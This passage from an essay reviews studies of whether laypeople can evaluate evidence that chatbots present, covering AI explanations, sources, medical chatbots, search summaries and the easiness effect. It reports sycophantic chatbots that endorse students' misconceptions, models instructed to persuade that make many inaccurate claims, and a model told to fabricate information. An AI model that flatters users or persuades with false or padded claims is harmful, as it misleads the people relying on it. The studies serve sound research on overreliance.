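A short test is also too imprecise to assess one person well. In Drummond and Fischhoff's first group, the scale had a reliability of 0.62, so the typical error was about 1.5 questions (2.45 × √0.38). Someone who scored 6 could easily score 4 or 8 on a similar test. In her doctoral thesis, Caliciuri examined earlier reviews of scientific reasoning research and found that the field's central concept was ambiguous and that evidence that its measures were valid had not accumulated.

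Drummond and Fischhoff report that people who did well on the Scientific Reasoning Scale were also better at using the information in a drug facts box. But in their first experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, people rated a study more highly when it supported their existing view of the law. High scorers were more critical of the evidence in general but just as biased. In a later experiment, taking the reasoning test first reduced the bias only when people were also told to apply the same skills to the article.

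Above all, the tests measure what people can do without an explanation, and a good survey of evidence provides one. The articles in those experiments show how. The law let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26. In one of the studies, the share of 19- to 25-year-olds who had delayed medical care because of its cost fell by 5.6 percentage points after the law took effect. An improving economy might have caused this, so the researchers also looked at people aged 26 to 34, whom the rule did not affect. Their share fell by only 1.6 points, leaving a difference of 4 points that the law might explain.

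Economists call this method difference in differences. A reader who has never heard of it, and who would get the blood pressure question wrong, may still follow the subtraction and see why it matters. She is less likely to ask whether something else changed for people under 26 in the same years, unless the article includes that question.

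## Whether people can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one

A survey of evidence helps a reader reach the right answer only if the sounder case also persuades her more. An argument is sound, in the everyday sense, if its claims are true and support its conclusion, and persuasive if it changes people's minds. Tests of numeracy or scientific reasoning cannot settle whether sounder arguments persuade people more, because people may sense that a study is weak without ever having heard of a confound, or be able to define one but not think to look for it. Researchers have therefore given participants good and bad evidence from scientists, expert witnesses and chatbots, and recorded what they believed.

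### Guessing which findings will hold up

Researchers have repeated well-known social science studies and, in several cases, did not get the original result. Because psychologists now know which findings held up, they can use them to test laypeople's judgement. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 such findings had held up. People were right 59% of the time when they had only descriptions of the studies, and 67% of the time when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was.

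The added information was a Bayes factor with a verbal label such as "moderate evidence". A Bayes factor works like the likelihood ratios in the four-study example. Participants did not have to work out how much a study should count, because a statistician's calculation had already done so. Their improvement shows that laypeople can use a stated weight, which is easier than finding it themselves.

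The 59% figure is better evidence of unaided judgement. It is above chance, but about as reliable as the worse of Huemer's two measuring devices, which he advises people to ignore when they have a better one. Laypeople may also judge social science better than other subjects, because they have spent their lives watching how others behave. That experience can give them good reasons to find a result about people implausible, whereas few parents have comparable experience of how fluoride affects a developing brain.

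### Flawed studies in court

Jurors have to judge research that an expert presents to them, and they often have no training in research. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave 223 people eligible for jury service a written account of a child sexual abuse trial. An expert for the defence described a study he had done on witnesses' memory and suggestibility. Some people read about a valid study, while others read about one with no control group, one with a confound, or one in which the experimenter could have influenced the results.

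Mock jurors rated the valid study more highly than the one without a control group, but not more highly than the other two flawed studies. One of those two had experimenter bias, which is also the problem in the coffee-tasting question. Many Italian adults got that question wrong even though the wording hinted at the problem, and the mock jurors had no such hint.

Courts rely on opposing lawyers and experts to challenge unreliable evidence. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at noticing the flaws in a bad study. Cross-examination helped more in a later experiment, *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015), but the flaw it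 tested was a missing control group, the only one that the earlier mock jurors had noticed without help.

A survey that attaches a critic to every study could have the same effect as the opposing expert, making readers more doubtful in general without helping them tell which studies deserve the doubt. Supporters of AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, need it to help the judge tell which claims deserve doubt.

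### When a chatbot explains a wrong answer

Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually doesn't hear from an opposing expert. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation or a list of sources helps such readers catch mistakes. They recruited 308 American adults online and gave each eight factual questions with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

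Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, but the researchers did not tell participants this, or whether their own answers were correct. Some of Theta's answers were a single sentence. Others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each form. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations, asking it to justify the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

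| What came with Theta's answer | Users right when Theta was right | Users right when Theta was wrong | Users right overall, with Theta right 50% of the time | Users right overall, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

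An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, 17.2% of those who saw an explanation alone got the question right, compared with 21.8% of those who saw a bare answer. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that explanations helped people considerably when Theta was right but not when it was wrong. Sources alone helped in both cases.

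Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave paragraph-long explanations without sources almost the same average rating whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51).

People would probably do better than this on ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues based their questions on two children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people accepted 78.2% of its wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones.

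If Theta were right nine times in ten and people reacted to it in the same way, an explanation alone would produce more correct answers than sources alone (last column of the table). The two would produce the same number if Theta were right about 75% of the time. Above that rate, people given explanations would do better even if they were no better at judging arguments, because they would accept more of what Theta tells them and most of it would be true.

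Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could find the mistakes without specialist knowledge. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

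Sources gave people a better chance of answering correctly, but participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link reached the right answer in just 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although people who open links may be more careful to begin with.

Asking for more explanation may mainly add confidence. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggestions for follow-up requests, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 47 second attempts, they became more confident 19 times but changed their answer only three times. The sample is small, so this is only weak evidence that questioning a chatbot at length can make users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

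### Evidence on the same page

People seem to do better when the evidence itself is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the page showed a language model's prediction of whether it was true or false, the model's stated certainty, and two documents of evidence that people could click to open.

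One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model predicted that this was false. One group of participants saw an explanation of each prediction, which in this case was that the claim came from a misleading quotation. According to the original text, a windmill on a bad site might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A second group saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation.

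Participants had to either use the prediction or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, people accepted 68% to 83% of the wrong answers, depending on what came with them.

Much of that contrast could come from the tasks. Warren and colleagues let people choose "do more research", which expresses doubt without deciding that the AI is wrong, whereas Kim's participants had to pick an answer. Warren and colleagues also told people to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, which removed one of the hardest parts of evaluating evidence. They had replaced claims that people found too vague or too difficult in early trials, while Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that people get wrong. The result is still encouraging, because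 people without special training, given short, relevant documents, noticed that something was wrong with most of the incorrect predictions.

Participants also relied on cues unrelated to soundness. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was wrong as often when it was highly certain as when it was not. Its stated certainty therefore didn't indicate whether a prediction was correct, but people used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and only 46.5% of the others. Favoring high-certainty predictions would be sensible with a well-calibrated system, and participants had no way of knowing that this one was poorly calibrated.

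The documents did not name their sources, so some participants tried to guess from each one's style how trustworthy it was. Several treated statistics as a sign of quality. One wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although the page did not show where any of the numbers came from. An unsound argument can easily contain numbers, and a chatbot can add them to either side of a survey.

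### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

When a chatbot lists several possibilities, the user has to decide which fits best. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

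The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient. Each person listed the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

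When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. Both groups chose the right course of action about equally often, roughly 43% of the time.

Part of this loss came before the users had anything to evaluate. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 of the users had given only partial information in their first message. Without full information, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In an extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

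The rest of the loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

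On average, a conversation contained 0.75 correct suggestions and 1.46 wrong ones, and a final list contained 0.51 correct and 0.82 wrong. If everything on the lists came from the chatbots, users threw out roughly 44% of the wrong suggestions but also 31% of the correct ones, so they could tell the difference only to some extent.

The users' reasons varied. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested. This is a real way to test an explanation without medical training, but it appears to have been rare.

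The trial was in 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing out missing details. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would improve results with real users. The participants were also not ill, so they had less reason to take care than a real patient would. A list of possible conditions may also give few reasons for preferring one to another, so it falls short of a full survey of evidence. A chatbot that explained what distinguishes the conditions might have helped people more, although the explanations in Kim's experiment are a reason not to assume so.

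### A chatbot that agrees with the user

Many people have a theory before they ask a chatbot, and the chatbot may simply support it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its users too much. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, examined how sycophancy affects people who are still learning a subject. They asked 24 students to improve two machine learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. In one, for example, the data contained ten times as many examples of one group as of the other. The students worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas, and on the other with one that corrected those ideas. When a student had no mistaken ideas, the two chatbots were meant to behave alike.

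With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between them. They could see how well their programs performed, but the two programs were different, so a poor result was not clear evidence that the chatbot was the cause.

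The study is small, and its corrective chatbot was helped by another model, which knew the solutions and told it each student's inferred misconceptions. An ordinary chatbot often would not know that the user was mistaken. The students' failure to notice still matters, because users may not ask for a correction they need. A parent who asks why fluoride lowers children's IQ, instead of whether it does, could receive a survey of the evidence that leans towards her assumption. If she reacts like most of these students, she will find it as helpful as a balanced one.

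### More claims persuade more

Other researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds and then examined which conversations succeeded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

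The researchers told the models to use one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so a chatbot that answers follow-up questions may influence people more than a survey they read once.

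This approach seems to work because it includes more claims that a fact-checker could test. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the approaches, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, or about 3 points for every ten claims.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when it was instructed to give information, but its claims were less accurate. With that instruction, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With the other approaches, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A typical conversation therefore contained at least nine inaccurate claims when the model was instructed to give information, compared with about two at most under the other approaches.

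The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims quickly makes more mistakes, and those mistakes do little to make it less persuasive.

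These accuracy figures come from another language model that searched the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across all the conversations, it rated 81% of the claims accurate, even though the chatbots had been instructed to persuade.

### Whether listeners notice what is false

A year later, the group compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more.

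The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Participants also gave this AI lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, so they seem to have judged an argument's strength partly by its length.

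The researchers then asked whether the accurate claims explained the persuasion. They compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had given weight only to what was true, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

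Participants could also say whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but their answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This is the most direct evidence so far that people cannot pick out what is false in a fast conversation on a topic they have not studied.

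Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. They cannot separate these explanations with their data. Only the last is plainly a mistake, and the first can be correct reasoning, since many small pieces of evidence can add up.

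Whether it is correct depends on facts about the claims that a listener rarely knows. Suppose the four-study example had ten weak claims in favour instead of three. Someone who began at even odds should finish at 55% if all ten were true and independent, but at 19% if they all restated one finding, even though the two conversations could read almost identically.

The fact-checking in these experiments also scores claims one at a time, so it can miss a weak argument made of true claims. A chatbot could tell the parent that 18 of 19 high-quality studies linked fluoride with lower IQ. That claim would pass, but without the doses it would be a poor argument about American tap water. If listeners miss false claims, they are unlikely to do better at noticing true claims that don't support the conclusion.

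There are two reasons not to make too much of these results. First, the effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Second, the chatbots argued for only one side, whereas a survey of evidence also gives the reader claims on the other side, which may prompt her to question both.

But a survey still has to include some number of claims for each side. If people are swayed by quantity there as well, the side with the longer list has an advantage it may not deserve. A system could create this imbalance without any false statement or intention to persuade. For example, researchers have published far more studies of fluoride at high exposures than at 0.7 mg/L, so a survey that went through them one by one would mostly cover doses that few American children receive.

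## How much of the evidence people read and check

How much a chatbot's survey of the evidence helps people depends on how much of it they read and whether they check any of it. In the experiments on persuasion and fact-checking, researchers recruited people to read or discuss the arguments, but someone using a chatbot at home can stop after the first sentence. If she does, she learns no more than a verdict would have told her, and probably less.

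### Rational ignorance

Economists call it rational ignorance when someone does not learn about a question because the expected benefit does not justify the time, effort or money. The idea goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who wrote in 1957 that for a great many citizens "rational behavior excludes any investment whatever in political information per se" (quoted by the textbook publisher OpenStax).

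In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2013), the law professor Ilya Somin puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in a US presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. A voter may care a great deal who wins and still gain almost nothing by studying the candidates, because her vote will almost never change the result. Somin adds that political knowledge has hardly risen in decades, despite more schooling and the arrival of the internet. An AI system makes evidence easier to find, but this history suggests that difficulty in finding it was not the main reason voters knew so little.

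The parent with the fluoride question would have much less reason to read the same evidence before a town vote on fluoridation than before deciding whether to filter her own tap water. Her family would get the full benefit of a good choice about the filter, but after the vote she would get whatever most other voters chose.

Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist, replied in Cato Unbound (2013) that most voters have never asked themselves whether their vote will be decisive, so they can't have decided to stay ignorant because it won't be. Law & Liberty's *Somin and Friedman on Voter Ignorance* reports that 89% say influencing government policy is an important reason for their vote. If Somin is right, people would read more when reading took less time, but on Friedman's view a shorter survey of the evidence would do little for people who don't realise they need to find anything out.

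### What people click on

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary at the top of the page, typically 67 words long. Nearly nine in ten summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits) than one without (16%).

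Google searches that bring up a summary may involve different kinds of questions from those that don't. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that the differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they make no claim about cause.

Browsing records show what people did rather than what they remember doing, but they miss some kinds of checking. The researchers inferred each click from the next page a person visited, and collected no more than three sources per summary. They also reran the searches in April, so the summaries they collected may differ from the ones people saw. They would have counted someone who checked a claim by searching again as continuing to search. The records also cannot show whether a person who clicked then read the page,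 or whether the summary contained anything worth checking. Google, which has an obvious interest in the matter, called the study's methodology flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

A later experiment gives better evidence about cause. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on a computer, and a browser extension removed the AI summaries for a randomly chosen group of them, according to PPC Land. The researchers report in ProMarket that, over two weeks in early 2026, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Summaries therefore lead people to open fewer pages, but these results don't show whether those people were any worse informed.

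Chatbot answers often cite no sources for users to check. Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimates that 6.8% of ChatGPT's answers contained a citation in May 2026, up from about 1.3% in June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. The share was below average for health and lowest for education, at 4.8%. Many of the answers without citations may not have needed any, such as help with an email.

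When an answer has links, perhaps a quarter of people open one. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* (Science News Explores) describes an experiment in which roughly 800 people used a version of ChatGPT with links, and about one in four clicked on at least one. Participants in the Theta experiment also opened a link about a quarter of the time. These people knew they were in a study, which may explain why they clicked much more often than the people Pew tracked. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey for UK publishers in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link. Publishers have a stake in that result because they lose money when people don't click.

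Surveys can reach people in many countries and ask about their reasons. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of people across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of that gap arises because only 9% use chatbots for news at all. Roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news. The institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that makes them look good.

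### Thirty people with Google and a chatbot

Clicks and surveys don't show how people use a source once they open it. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 look things up during video calls in the summer of 2023. Each first researched whether a friend with money problems should buy an expensive juice detox kit, then chose one of ten other topics, such as water fluoridation. They researched both questions with Google and with Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that listed its sources.

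With Google, all 30 opened at least three sources, and 23 went to official or academic ones even when these were not the top results. With Bing-Chat, only half opened the links. Those who did mainly wanted to see whether the chatbot had summarised its sources accurately, not whether independent sources agreed. Checking a summary against its sources can catch a misquotation but not a poor choice of sources. If a chatbot accurately summarised three weak fluoride studies for the parent, she would find that the summary matched the studies.

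Twelve people said they judged the chatbot by the kind of sources it listed, usually by recognizing a name and without evaluating the sources themselves. Nobody asked the chatbot what most scientists thought or why it had picked those sources, although the researchers had introduced them to such questions in an earlier session. Asking what most scientists thought would have told them the expert consensus, which Anderson's procedure for laypeople relies on.

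The interviews give reason for some caution about people's own accounts of checking. Twenty-six participants said that an author's expertise mattered when they used Google, but only four paid attention to who the author was while searching, and only one of those four looked for more information about the author. Reading more also did not always mean checking more. Sixteen people used both Google and the chatbot to look for material that supported what they already believed. One who disapproved of disposable utensils asked the chatbot for the disadvantages of bamboo ones.

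The study is too small to estimate how common any of this is, and people probably try harder when a researcher is watching. Most participants had also hardly used a chatbot before, and regular users may have developed better or worse habits since. In the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode monthly went no further than its answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users.

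### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong AI answers partly because checking them is more work than it is worth. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

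On the largest mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted on the maze. On smaller mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. The researchers think this is because small mazes take little effort to solve, so the route saves little work. People given the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did no better than people given no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 people, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion.

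Checking most written surveys of evidence means opening the studies they cite. Making the evidence easier to check helps only readers who know what a mistake looks like, and many people cannot recognise a confound even when they are looking straight at it.

Later experiments support part of this account. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot answered questions about customer data, such as what share of South African mobile users had added items to their carts. Some people could click on a figure to see which data it came from. The chatbot occasionally gave wrong figures, and these people seemed to rate them as less accurate than people who saw computer code or no explanation did. A link to the relevant data takes much less effort to use than a link to a long article.

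*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that logged how often people clicked on links or searched the web while using a language model. How the model displayed its uncertainty significantly changed how much they checked. With one display, people checked more when the model was wrong than when it was right, which is a good use of limited time. Another display reduced outside checking, possibly because it was clear enough for people to judge the answer without leaving the page, so a low click rate does not necessarily mean people were careless.

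Being able to check easily does not help much if people check in the wrong place. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could consult other sources, but many still relied on a chatbot too much or too little. Those who trusted it most either did not check its answers or asked the same chatbot to confirm them. Checking properly also takes time. In the Theta experiment, people took longer when they had sources.

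### When reading does not pay even if it is free

Reading the evidence takes time, and it may also lead a user to reject a correct answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an AI system's verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, and that a user who reads the evidence corrects half of the wrong verdicts but overturns 5% of the right ones. Out of every 100 verdicts, she keeps 76 of the 80 right ones and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She ends up right 86% of the time, six percentage points more often than if she had accepted every verdict.

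If the system is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reader makes herself worse off.

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Right if she accepts every verdict | Right verdicts she keeps | Wrong verdicts she corrects | Right after reading | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 10% | 86% | +6 |
| 10% | 90% | 85.5% | 5% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 5% | 95% | 90.25% | 2.5% | 92.75% | −2.25 |

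She has become no worse at judging evidence, but there are fewer errors left for her to correct and more right answers for her to spoil. If *e* is the share of wrong verdicts, reading helps her only when

0.5 × *e* > 0.05 × (1 − *e*),

which means when *e* is above 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. For this reader, the break-even reliability, above which users do better with a verdict than with a survey of evidence, is therefore about 91%.

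The result depends heavily on how often she overturns right verdicts. If she overturned only 1% of them, reading would still gain her about 1.5 points with a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and her break-even reliability would be 98%. Real readers may be much less careful. In the Theta experiment, people who had sources but no explanation rejected 26.6% of the right answers and corrected 31.8% of the wrong ones. At those rates, they would have done better to accept every answer unless Theta was wrong more than about 46% of the time. But those questions were unusually misleading, so people probably reject fewer right answers in ordinary use.

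Even when reading the evidence improves accuracy, it may not be worth the time. Suppose reading takes 15 minutes and the user values her time at $20 an hour, so it costs her $5. If it raises her chance of being right by six percentage points, reading is worthwhile when being right is worth more than $5/0.06, or about $83, to her. A parent deciding about her own tap water may easily value being right more than that.

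If she is voting on fluoridation and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, the right outcome would have to be worth more than $830,000 to her to justify reading. With Somin's figure of 1 in 60 million, it would have to be worth about $5 billion. These sums count only her own gain, as the theory of rational ignorance usually does. If she also cares about 20,000 neighbours, a benefit of about $42 to each would justify reading before the local vote.

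### High stakes, and checking for other people

Supporters of surveys can reply that people skip the evidence on trivial questions but would read it when the answer matters. Pew's 1% does not count against this, because it is an average over every kind of search. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 114 people who each solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent and others for 50 cents. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. Somin makes a similar point against Friedman, according to Law & Liberty. He argues that people would study much harder if they sat on a small committee that chose the president, and that jurors, whose votes matter a great deal, already perform better than voters.

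People also say they check more when an error would matter more. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of how people deal with false AI answers, was more likely to check when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they knew little about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. Another checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. Checking only those answers saves time but misses plausible mistakes, which a layperson is least able to notice without checking.

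High stakes give people a reason to try harder, which is enough to solve a maze but not to evaluate a study if they don't know what a control group is for. The mock jurors missed two of the three planted flaws in research they had just read about, although real jurors might try harder. A policy question can also have high stakes for a whole country but very low stakes for an individual reader, so its importance to the country may not be enough to get people to read the evidence.

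People can benefit from evidence they don't check themselves, because a few readers with the time and skill can find a mistake and report it. Suppose 10,000 people see the same AI summary and 1% of them open a source. If each of those 100 people independently had a 2% chance of spotting and reporting a particular mistake, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them would do so. They would have much less to check if the AI gave only a verdict.

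Some people check evidence on behalf of others. Tiller and colleagues did this when they published their audit of chatbots' health answers, and critics of Taylor and colleagues' fluoride meta-analysis did something similar. Click counts cannot measure how often ordinary users check for others, because they do not record whether a visitor who found a mistake told anyone.

A chatbot's answers are harder to check in this way than a published article, since each user may get a different answer in a private conversation. If the parent's answer contains an invented study, she may be the only person who sees it. If another user catches a similar mistake, the parent benefits only if that user reports it and the developer fixes the cause, or if the correction appears where the parent will see it or the system will retrieve it.

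## Whether people notice when a question is beyond them

People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it or ask for help. Hardwig advises laypeople to defer to someone who knows more when a question is beyond them. A layperson who can't tell that it is may instead read a clear survey of the evidence, draw her own conclusion and trust it too much.

Suppose a user reads surveys of the evidence on 100 yes-or-no questions. When she judges the evidence herself, she is right 90% of the time on 50 of them but only 55% of the time on the other 50. She could instead accept verdicts that are right 85% of the time on both kinds of question. She will be right on about 72 questions if she judges them all herself and 85 if she always defers. She does best, with 87 or 88, if she defers only on the 50 hard questions. But if she recognises only half of the hard ones and defers on those, she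 will be right on just 80. She has to recognise at least 42 of the 50 to do better than she would by always deferring.

Easy science texts can leave readers more convinced of the claims and more confident in their own judgement, which is known as the easiness effect. Some psychologists therefore worry that clear writing makes hard questions harder to recognise.

### Plain words and technical words

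*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read scientific arguments about medical questions (the topic is given in Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*). The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. People who read the easy versions agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to ask an expert. The subject was equally complicated in both versions, so the researchers argue that plain wording could not have given readers the background knowledge to judge it.

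In 2017, Scharrer's team repeated the test with real articles, as Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. The participants, 73 Germans with varied education, imagined that a friend had asked them about a health claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles for medical professionals and two from the popular press, without knowing where they came from. People agreed more with the claims after reading the popular articles. They also felt more confident in their understanding and less in need of an expert, although they admitted they were not completely confident.

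These articles were more realistic than the texts in the earlier experiments, but they probably differed in more than vocabulary. A newspaper may leave out a study's limitations as well as its jargon, and readers who don't know about those limitations can't be cautious about them.

The 2021 experiment controlled the texts more closely. Its participants were 43 German students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words. Two texts explained climate change by human causes (methane emissions and deforestation), and two by natural ones (the sun's activity and the earth's orbit). One text of each kind was easy and the other was difficult. The students answered on scales from 1 to 7.

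| Rating after reading | Easy texts | Difficult texts | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 | 0.15 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in judging the claim with present knowledge | 3.95 | 3.28 | 0.15 |
| Wish to consult an expert and rely on their judgement | 4.28 | 4.63 | 0.14 |

By convention, a partial eta squared of 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one. The study's values look especially large because every student read both kinds of text, so the analysis can exclude lasting differences between students.

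Part of the effect came from the technical wording of the difficult texts, which made students less convinced than they were before reading. The published averages imply that agreement started at about 4.1 for both kinds of text. It rose by 0.3 points after an easy text and fell by 0.2 after a difficult one.

Wording had a clear effect only when a text supported what the students already believed. When a text named the sun or the earth's orbit as the cause, they were hesitant whether the wording was easy or difficult. Scharrer and her colleagues suggest that contrary claims reminded the students how little they knew, though they accept that a sample of 43 was too small to rule out a smaller effect. A parent who is already suspicious of fluoride might therefore gain much more confidence from the half of a plainly written survey that supports her suspicion than from the other half.

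The students also explained their judgements in a letter to an imaginary friend. When a text was difficult, about a third mentioned that it was hard to understand, but few mentioned ease when a text was easy. They seem to have noticed when difficult wording put them off, but not when easy wording persuaded them.

### Simple and technical videos

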